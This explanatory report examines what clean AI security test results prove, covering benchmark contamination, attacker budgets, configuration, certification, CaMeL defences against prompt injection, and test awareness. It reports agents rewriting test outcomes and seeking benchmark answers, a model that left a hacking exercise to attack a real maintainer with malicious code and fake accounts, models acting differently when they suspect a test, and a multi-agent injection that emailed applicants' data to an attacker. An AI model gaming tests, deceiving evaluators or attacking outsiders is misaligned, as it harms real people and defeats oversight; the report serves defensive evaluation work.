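Mathur adds that AISI ran all the tests with the internet off. Because of the router mistake, the results do not show that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might make the models more effective than they were in this test.

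AISI had spent five months building the simulated network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed against it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Other tests also show AI models rapidly getting better at attacks, though less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any of the most difficult. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded on 73% of attempts. A claim that a system withstood AI attackers should therefore include the date of the test and the name of the attacking model.

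### How public tests lose their value

A published test can lose its value even if attackers do not improve. Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss this problem in benchmarks that score how well AI agents find and exploit vulnerabilities. Models may train on the problems or their published solutions. If most vulnerabilities in a 2024 benchmark have since received patches and detailed write-ups, an agent trained in 2026 may score well by remembering the answers. Similarly, a system trained on the published attacks in a static test of a defence resists those attacks without necessarily resisting others.

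Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark's format without using its questions. Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesize that general knowledge of how such tests work may be enough to raise a model's score. If they are right, keeping the test questions out of the training data would not fully solve the problem.

Flaws in the test environment can also inflate scores. An audit cited by Abdelnabi and colleagues found that agents could rewrite test outcomes through configuration files, and that every task in some well-known benchmarks could be exploited in similar ways. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online, some agents recognised after about 30 million tokens that they were in a test and searched for the benchmark itself. Evaluators can plant canary strings where an honest agent has no reason to look, and distrust the score of any agent that reproduces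 one.

These inflated scores make clean results harder to interpret because evaluators may use the same agents to look for weaknesses in other systems. An agent's benchmark score is then a kind of positive control, or evidence that the agent can find weaknesses when they exist. If the agent got that score by memorising answers or altering the grading, its failure to find anything in a new system is much weaker evidence that the system is secure than evaluators would assume from the score.

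Testing a model on newer problems can reveal some of the inflation in its score. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the public ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memorisation may explain some of that gap, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder.

### Is an unlimited attacker a fair test?

A developer could reasonably object that a defence need not withstand everything the researchers tried, because real attackers have limited time and money, and many see less than the attackers in these studies did. Some of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and participants in the human competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never learn what the agent did with it, and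 a service can suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, as with a good cipher. But they do not count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. They also think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

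An attacker with limited resources is a legitimate threat model as long as the evaluator states the limits on the attacker's attempts, knowledge and feedback. The sandwich defence leaked one phrase to an attacker with 250 attempts and the secrets to an attacker with 2,770. Both results are correct for their budgets, but summarising either as "resists prompt injection" would be misleading.

Measuring the effort needed for a successful attack can also show progress that a pass-or-fail test would hide. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed, so all of them would have failed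 a pass-or-fail test.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a monetary budget for testing whether agents can cheat on a benchmark. If an agent has not compromised the test environment after spending $10,000, for example, the evaluators treat the environment as effectively secure. They do not consider this a guarantee. The amount of testing a fixed budget buys also changes quickly. On Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at its median cost of $168, compared with about 23 runs of GPT-6 Astra at $429. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models with comparable abilities and freely downloadable weights to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

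A budget should also allow for attacks that someone else has already found, because an attacker without the resources to search for an attack may only need to copy one. In the competition that Zou describes, between 15% and 50% of successful attacks also worked on other models, depending on the model.

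## Does a result hold for any configuration other than the one tested?

Evaluators set the attacker's budget and also choose which version of a model to test, what instructions to give it and which tools to connect. Any of these choices can determine whether an attack works, so a clean result applies directly only to the configuration tested. Applying the result to another configuration requires a reason to think that the differences do not matter.

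For an AI agent, the declaration should fix at least ten things:

| Item | How a change can alter the result |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | A new version may obey injected instructions that the old one ignored, or the reverse. |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Deleting one rule may remove the only thing that stopped an attack. |
| Tools | Adding a mailbox gives a hijacked agent a way to send files out. |
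| Permissions | A hijacked agent with read-only access cannot delete a database. One with write access can. |
| Data sources | An agent that starts to read public web pages also reads whatever strangers have written there. |
| Safeguards | A filter may be on during the test and off in the product, or the other way round. |
| Sampling settings | More randomness can make rare harmful answers more frequent. |
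| Attacker access | An attacker who sees a filter's score can use it to improve the next attempt. |
| Attempt budget | A defence may survive 250 attempts and fail after 2,000. |
| Date | Attackers acquire new methods and better models. |

Even a short system prompt can have a large effect. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that the company SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 in 2025. The model scored 2.4% for security with no safety instructions and 43.4% with a basic set (higher is better). When the attacker is an AI agent, the result can also depend on how much computing power the agent is allowed. AISI reports that raising this cap changes an agent's measured capability, so a system that withstands an agent under a low cap may not withstand it under a higher one.

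A clean result can also depend on where the task starts. In AISI's tests of whether models sabotage safety research, no model did so unprompted. When the evaluators started models partway through a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6.

A software update should not automatically void a result, because then no result would ever apply to a product in use. Evaluators can often judge whether a result still holds by looking at how the safeguard works. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested blocks exact copies of a secret whichever model wrote them, so that part of the result should still hold if the model changes. A rule in the system prompt works only if the model follows it, and a new model may not.

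### How Common Criteria limits its certificates

Common Criteria, the international certification scheme, makes these limits explicit. A laboratory evaluates a product or system, called the Target of Evaluation, only against the security claims listed in a document called the Security Target. The vendor can take these claims from a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for a class of products such as firewalls or smart cards. The laboratory also takes as given any assumptions the vendor makes about the product's surroundings and the attackers it will face.

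Certificates often carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims. A higher level means more checking, but the claims may be just as narrow and the assumptions just as favorable to the product.

Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 were certified against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes that every other system the computer communicates with is "under the same management control" and follows the same security policy. That assumption could hold on a closed office network, but it excludes a computer that opens a stranger's website. The certified configuration also did not include the security patches that Microsoft kept publishing, so owners had to leave that configuration to fix known vulnerabilities.

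A declaration can also be wrong. In 2017, researchers found a flaw, known as ROCA, in how some certified smart card products generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The Security Target stated that the product used the standard algorithm, but it used the manufacturer's own unpublished algorithm, which a German laboratory had approved. Outside cryptographers had never had a chance to analyse it.

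Evaluators of AI agents have made similar mistakes. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field as of July 2026, discusses three incidents that Anthropic disclosed. In these incidents, the prompt described a hacking exercise as an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access, and models reached real organisations' systems. Siddik recommends that evaluators list every tool, credential and network route before a run and test the routes.

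### How much do measured results vary?

Siddik also collects published success rates, ranging from 24% to 98%, for attacks that plant instructions in an agent's data or memory. The two ends of the range measure different things, so the spread does not show how configuration affects one kind of attack.

The 24% is about how often an agent built on GPT-4 was compromised across the 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark. The 98% is how often an attack called GhostWriter got its planted text stored. GhostWriter's activation rate was 60%. Another attack, MINJA, stored its text 95% of the time and succeeded from start to finish 70% of the time. If storage alone does not count as success, the range shrinks to between 24% and 70%. Siddik attributes the spread to differences in the agents, in the routes of attack and in whether defences were on. Because these all vary at once, nobody can tell how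 much of the remaining gap any one of them caused.

A study of software scanners comes closer to a controlled comparison. Semgrep searches source code for vulnerable patterns without running it, and users can write their own rules for it. In *Semgrep∗*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) ran four such tools on production code with known vulnerabilities. Each tool detected between 11.2% and 26.5% of the vulnerabilities, and together they detected 38.8%. The researchers then wrote new Semgrep rules based on what the tools had missed, which raised Semgrep's detection rate to 44.7%.

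*CauSec* (Khan, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) quotes the counts behind this improvement as 26 of 170 vulnerabilities detected before and 76 after. (The 2024 abstract gives the improvement as 181%, which would fit a starting count of 27 better than 26.) Semgrep missed 144 vulnerabilities with one set of rules and 94 with the other in the same code, so the declaration should also include the detector's configuration.

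The 44.7% probably overstates how well the new rules work. Bennett and colleagues wrote the rules after studying the misses and, judging by the denominator of 170, tested them on the same vulnerabilities. The gain could be smaller on unfamiliar code. Khan and colleagues also object to the wider conclusion that configuring one tool works better than combining several, because it bases a causal claim on a single observed comparison.

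### The skill that was scanned and the commands that ran

The commands an agent runs can differ from what a scanner examined in a skill, because the agent decides which commands to issue when it follows the skill's instructions. Taneja and Weber (2026) measured this difference in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They work for Pheo, which makes software that checks an agent's commands just before they run, so the company has an interest in showing that scanning is not enough.

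They selected 40 skills that all of ClawHub's scanners had rated clean. Those scanners seldom flag the same skills. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 followed each skill's documentation inside a disposable container. One skill crashed the test program. The agent issued 144 commands across the other 39, and Pheo's software sorted the commands by consequence, such as reading credentials, deleting data or running code from the internet.

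| Command | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appears word for word in the documentation | 2 | 1.4% |
| Differs, but its type of consequence appears in the documentation's code blocks | 92 | 63.9% |
| Its type of consequence appears in no code block | 50 | 34.7% |

The agent combined steps, added options and inserted its own checks, so approving only the exact commands in the documentation would have blocked nearly everything it did. The 34.7% figure is more relevant to scanning, because a scanner can handle different wording if it is designed for the same kinds of action.

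All 50 of those commands fell into the software's generic category for shell commands, the default when no more specific rule matches. Taneja and Weber therefore report that they never saw the agent produce a more severe type of action than the documentation contained. If each of the 39 skills counts as one trial, this result gives an upper bound of 7.4% on the share of similar skills for which the agent would produce a more severe type. The sample covers only skills whose documentation has at least one specific type of action in its code blocks, and these are a small part of the registry.

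That reassurance also depends on the software that sorted the commands. In its makers' benchmark, it missed all three cases in which an agent downloads a program with one command and runs it with another. It could therefore classify a dangerous action in that form as generic. The agent did split one skill's install command into a download and an inspection of the file, though it had no malicious purpose.

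A registry's verdict also doesn't account for the operator's rules, so a skill can be correctly rated clean and still be forbidden where it is used. Of 29,257 skills that all the scanners and ClawHub's language model judge rated clean, Pheo's software found 705 whose documentation instructs an action that many operators forbid. Most of these instructions are to download a script and run it immediately. A small startup might accept that from a known vendor, while a bank might not allow it from anyone. One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705, and 134 others for the rest. Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the skills by hand, confirmed 92 and saw no sign of malice in any of those.

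### Passing by failing the task

An agent that cannot reach the dangerous step will pass a safety test. Taneja and Weber ran into this problem in a second experiment, which measured how often the agent attempted one of those forbidden actions. They recorded attempts with 4 of 54 skills in an early version of the experiment and 23 of 53 in a later one.

They think the main cause was whether the agent's commands ran. In a pilot with execution disabled, the agent used all four of its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation step. The later version also selected skills differently, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of execution. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent was far more cautious than it was.

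Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, scored agents so that an action never taken did not count as a safe one. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three agents 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, and checked whether they mishandled sensitive information when no attacker was involved. For each task, the researchers wrote separate yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. If a criterion asked whether an email had disclosed health information and the agent never sent the email, the judge marked it "NA" and left it out of the safety percentage.

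A safety score that leaves out such cases may still be based on only a few criteria. Suppose an agent faces 100 safety criteria and fails so early in most tasks that 80 of them become NA. If it violates none of the other 20, its safety score is 100%. If the criteria are treated as independent trials, 20 without a violation give an upper bound of 14% on the violation rate. Counting the 80 as passes would wrongly lower the bound to 3%. Baek and colleagues therefore also track how often criteria are NA, to distinguish an agent that handled the risk safely from one that never encountered it.

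They also had each institute build its own test environment for the same scenarios. If an agent passes in both environments, its result is less likely to be due to one set of tools or one simulated user. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

### When a model infers that it is being tested

A capable agent may notice features of the test and act differently because of them. UK AISI had to consider this possibility after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing models' hacking ability under deliberately permissive conditions. *Incident Report* describes these conditions as open internet access with some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's Mythos 5 left the exercise and attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. In its reasoning, it called the people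 it was targeting "personas".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's attempt to find out why. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to keep working. The investigators took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited it to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its commands. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

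After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples with a further section instructing it not to. Direct questions alone would have given a much more favourable picture of this model than an evaluation of its actions. Five other models also often attacked where they had said that an attack would do harm.

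In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic had described milder forms of such behaviour in earlier system cards, its published reports on its models, but it considers these incidents more serious than any described there.

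To see how general the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped before trying, they looked in its reasoning for why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
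| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have clean results for delivery, but the results are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might deliver an attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, but the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much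 from better recognition of tests.

Suppose that a model recognises a share w of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate u when it does not recognise the test. The observed failure rate is then

(1 − w) × u.

After 520 clean trials, the upper bound on this product is 0.57%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound on u is ten times higher, at 5.7%. If it recognises them all, the result places no limit on u. It is hard to estimate w. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the true share could lie anywhere between those figures or outside them.

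Recognition can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to apply to real networks. The investigators point out that the attacks still broke its instructions.

Adding information about the maintainer did not stop Mythos 5's attack in the replays, which is strong evidence that a lack of that information does not explain the attack. The replays do not measure how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use, with its safeguards on and no hacking exercise to complete. The edits also went into a summary, while an operator would normally put limits on scope in the system prompt or the user's request. AISI favours the explanation that the model reasoned toward whatever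 conclusion let it finish the task, but the evidence for this is largely the model's own written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

### Covering many configurations with few tests

Testing every configuration of a system can require many trials. An agent with ten settings, each on or off, has 2^10 = 1,024 configurations. Running a 520-prompt benchmark on all of them would take 532,480 trials.

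Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every small group of settings instead of every complete configuration. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, which makes 180 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them at once. The six tests below cover all 180 (1 is on, 0 is off):

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
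| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every setting is off in test 1, which covers "both off" for every pair. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two groups of three tests chosen from five share at least one test, so every pair of settings is on together at least once. Because the groups are all different, each setting in a pair is also on in at least one test where the other is off.

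This works well for accidental faults, since most depend on one setting or on two that conflict. If a program crashes whenever compression and encryption are both on, one of the six tests will have both on and will probably reveal the crash. The tests may miss a fault that needs an unusual combination of five settings, but ordinary users will rarely use that combination either.

An attack may depend on three settings at once. Suppose that setting A lets the agent browse the web, B lets it send email, and C requires a person to approve each email. A web page with a hidden instruction can make the agent send out a private file only if A and B are on and C is off. The six tests include each pair of these values: A and B on in test 2, A on and C off in test 4, and B on and C off in test 5. No test has all three, so the tests miss a weakness that exists in 128 of the 1,024 configurations.

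These tests cover 660 of the 960 possible combinations of three values. Twelve well-chosen tests can cover all 960, but an attacker may still exploit a combination of four or five values. Attackers can also search many customers' systems for one with a vulnerable combination, or persuade a user to turn on the missing tool.

A conflict between two settings often causes a failure as soon as both are on, but a security weakness stays hidden until somebody sends the right input, so each of the six configurations needs its own set of attacks. If evaluators divide 520 trials among the six, each gets about 87, and a clean result puts an upper bound of about 3.4% on the attack success rate for each configuration. Running all 520 on one configuration would lower that bound to 0.57% for that configuration. When the operator intends to deploy only one configuration, evaluators usually learn more by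 running all the trials on it.

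## Can repeated evaluations, or evidence other than tests, establish more?

Repeated evaluations can all miss the same flaw. Infineon's cryptographic library went through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations in 14 years, and they all missed a flaw that Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed in 2024 as EUCLEAK. Infineon is one of the biggest makers of secure elements, small chips that store secret keys and calculate with them. Many products rely on these chips, including the YubiKey 5, a widely used device for logging in to websites.

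The flaw is a timing difference in one computation. To sign a message with ECDSA, a standard signature method, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n.

Here d is the private key, r and s make up the signature, n is a public constant, and anyone can work out h from the message. Someone who learns k can therefore solve the equation for d. Infineon's library took slightly longer to calculate the inverse for some values than for others. Those differences showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and a few minutes of recordings were enough for Roche to recover the key and clone the device.

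An attacker needs physical access to the chip, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the problem as moderate and adds that the attacker must know which accounts to target, and sometimes a password or PIN. Roche and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, both advise people to keep using the affected keys, because logging in without one is riskier.

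Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with repaired software, while its analysis of other products continued, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. One of them, dated 2 October (BSI, 2024), is that product's fifth recertification and covers only the new software version. The new certificates are good evidence about the known flaw, because the evaluators knew what to look for, but much weaker evidence about unknown flaws, because the same scheme had missed this one.

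### Why repetition helps less than it seems to

If each evaluation had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 would miss it would be 2^-80, or about one in 10^24. Either the evaluations shared a blind spot or each had a far lower chance of finding the flaw. For 80 independent misses to have even a 5% probability, each evaluation could have had at most a 3.7% chance of finding it. A shared blind spot is plausible because evaluators within one scheme follow the same guidance and may rely on earlier work on the same library. But EUCLEAK became famous because the evaluations missed it, so it doesn't show how many other flaws they caught.

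The cost of a shared blind spot can be calculated. Let m be the chance that a method misses a particular flaw. Two independent runs of the method both miss that flaw with probability m². Averaged over all flaws, this is

(average of m)² + variance of m.

The variance is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Otherwise, two runs miss more than a calculation from the average miss rate would suggest. For two different methods, with miss chances m₁ and m₂, the average chance that both miss is

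(average of m₁) × (average of m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂.

The covariance is positive if the flaws that one method tends to miss are also hard for the other. It is negative if each method is good at finding what the other misses. Suppose that flaws of kinds A and B are equally common:

| Method | Misses of kind A | Misses of kind B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code review, once | 10% | 90% | 50% |
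| Physical measurement, once | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Code review, twice | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| One of each | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Repeating the code review lowers the miss rate from 50% to 41%, while adding the physical measurement lowers it to 9%. Flaws that a method cannot detect at all stay hidden no matter how often evaluators repeat the method.

A second team is most useful if it has different equipment, access or ideas about how an attack might work. Roche, for example, first worked out how Infineon's library computed signatures by studying an older, more open product with a similar chip, then carried out the attack on a YubiKey. Running the same AI benchmark ten times with the same judge doesn't add any of these differences.

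### What a proof covers

Formal verification can establish a claim about every possible input. Developers write a specification of what a program must do and prove mathematically that the program meets it, with a computer checking every step. But the proof is about a model of the system, so it holds for the real system only if the proof's assumptions about the specification, the checking tools, the operating system, the hardware and any unverified code are correct.

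Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested such assumptions in three research prototypes. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for instance to keep copies of the same data, and its protocol is the set of rules by which they stay in agreement. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
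| --- | --- | --- |
| The protocol | 0 | – |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A user could hide extra commands inside a single request |
| The specification | 2 | It had no rule against carrying out the same request twice |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool approved every program |

The tool that approved everything failed much like the broken detectors in AI evaluations. It stopped reading after a message that gave the number of errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the prover (the program that checks the proof) had crashed. The prover crashed because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. As a result, the tool passed even a program that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues now recommend a kind of positive control, in which developers run the tools on programs that should fail.

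Fonseca and colleagues switched off the system's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this protection. The proof was valid, but a customer could easily have assumed that it covered duplicate requests.

Verification seems to have worked very well for the part it covered. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. They counted 12 in one year of bug reports for four mature, unverified systems. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because a bug in verified code survives only if a mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

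EUCLEAK describes an attack that a correct proof could have failed to rule out. Proving that Infineon's library always computed valid signatures would not have been enough, because the signatures were valid. The proof would also have had to cover how long the computation took.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Nobody has proved that a language model will ignore every malicious instruction it reads. A designer can instead put the model inside ordinary program code that limits the damage if the model obeys one. The output filter that Deep and colleagues attacked does this for secrets. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the idea to a whole agent. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder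 about a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. It records that the address came from an untrusted email.
4. Before the reminder goes out, a security policy checks the recipient. If the address is not a trusted one, the agent can ask the user for approval.

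An attacker's email might contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. This instruction may change the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that forwards a mailbox, so the agent does not forward it. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which is why CaMeL also needs the policy.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. Unlike a clean test result, this guarantee applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided the interpreter works as intended.

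The guarantee restricts the agent only as much as the plan does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports running CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file asked for. An attacker who controlled the file could then do almost anything the agent could, without departing from the plan.

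### What CaMeL costs

Garby and colleagues also measured how many banking tasks CaMeL completed when nobody was attacking it. They ran 16 tasks three times each, with two different models:

| Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Without them, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, so in this test the policies stopped very few attacks while reducing the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and two thirds of its task-and-attack pairs needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. An attacker who designed attacks to exploit the missing policies might therefore have succeeded much more often.

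Separating the two models also makes the system worse at its tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, giving every agent in a team its own CaMeL, with no policies, lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

A different design can reduce this drawback. Garby and colleagues built a rival agent whose plan can mark certain data as trusted in advance, such as the payment details in a file the user has named. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of the 48 tasks, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both exploited this permission when the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file that the attacker had replaced. CaMeL's developers treat that case as outside their threat model because the agent does exactly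 what the user requested.

### What CaMeL leaves out

The interpreter can have flaws. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL does not mark the variable as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email only if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker cannot simply insert this program, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text. But the example shows that the tracking has gaps, and CaMeL has no mathematical proof that rules out others.

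Policies also have limits. Users must write them and keep them up to date, and Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start to agree to everything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, which makes it hard to enforce a rule about the whole task, such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Their extension turns the plan into a finite model and checks every possible path through it before the agent calls any tool. It simplifies loops to keep the model finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

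*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps: CaMeL trusts the initial prompt, an attacker may be able to manipulate the text the user finally sees, and information can leak through side channels such as timing, which is how EUCLEAK worked.

The guarantee also fails to carry over from single agents to teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it pasted a summary of them into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though each agent's own guarantee had held.

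Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five models on 949 attacks each:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
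| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL or against GPT-4.1 with multi-CaMeL. If the attacks were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.32% for both systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the GPT-5.5 result as general robustness, because stronger attacks might work. For multi-CaMeL, there is also an argument, based on how the system works, that covers attacks outside the benchmark. This is the most important difference between the two systems, and a report that gave only the test results would omit it.

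### Standards for the development process

Another approach is to examine how an organisation develops its systems. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, argues for this, and Schneier recommends the report in *On AI Security* (2026). The institute argues that benchmarks do not measure even AI capabilities properly, and that security is harder still to measure because it emerges from the whole system, not from the model alone. Software security faced the same difficulty. Over about 30 years, it moved from attacking finished programs to reviewing code and design, and then to setting standards for the development process. The institute expects a similar move to work for AI security, which it places about where software security was in 1998.

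The institute's main example is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records companies' security activities. Black Duck reports that the latest edition recorded a 43% increase in automated security tests triggered by events during development. That increase does not show whether the companies' products have fewer vulnerabilities, and a company can carry out every recommended activity and still ship a serious flaw.

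The institute partly accepts this objection, since it says that even good processes will not provide a "security meter". Process evidence can still help an evaluator estimate how likely a product is to be secure before taking the test result into account. If careful developers do produce fewer flaws, a clean result on their product should inspire more confidence than the same result on a careless developer's. Measuring the difference would require comparing the vulnerabilities later found in the two groups' products, and counting activities cannot replace that comparison.

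Evidence about a company's process is more direct when the claim is about that process. For example, the certificate for Infineon's repaired chip includes a requirement on how the company handles reported flaws. This requirement is relevant to whether Infineon will fix the next reported flaw, but not to whether the chip has another flaw.

### Evidence after release

Once a product is in use, many more people can examine it, with methods the evaluators never considered. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, incident reports describe what has gone wrong, and monitoring can reveal attacks in progress. In 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour it had seen in its models over the previous six months. Willison singles out one about models in training that planted instructions to themselves in the summaries they write when a conversation is running out of space.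 Evaluators writing a test beforehand would probably not have looked for that.

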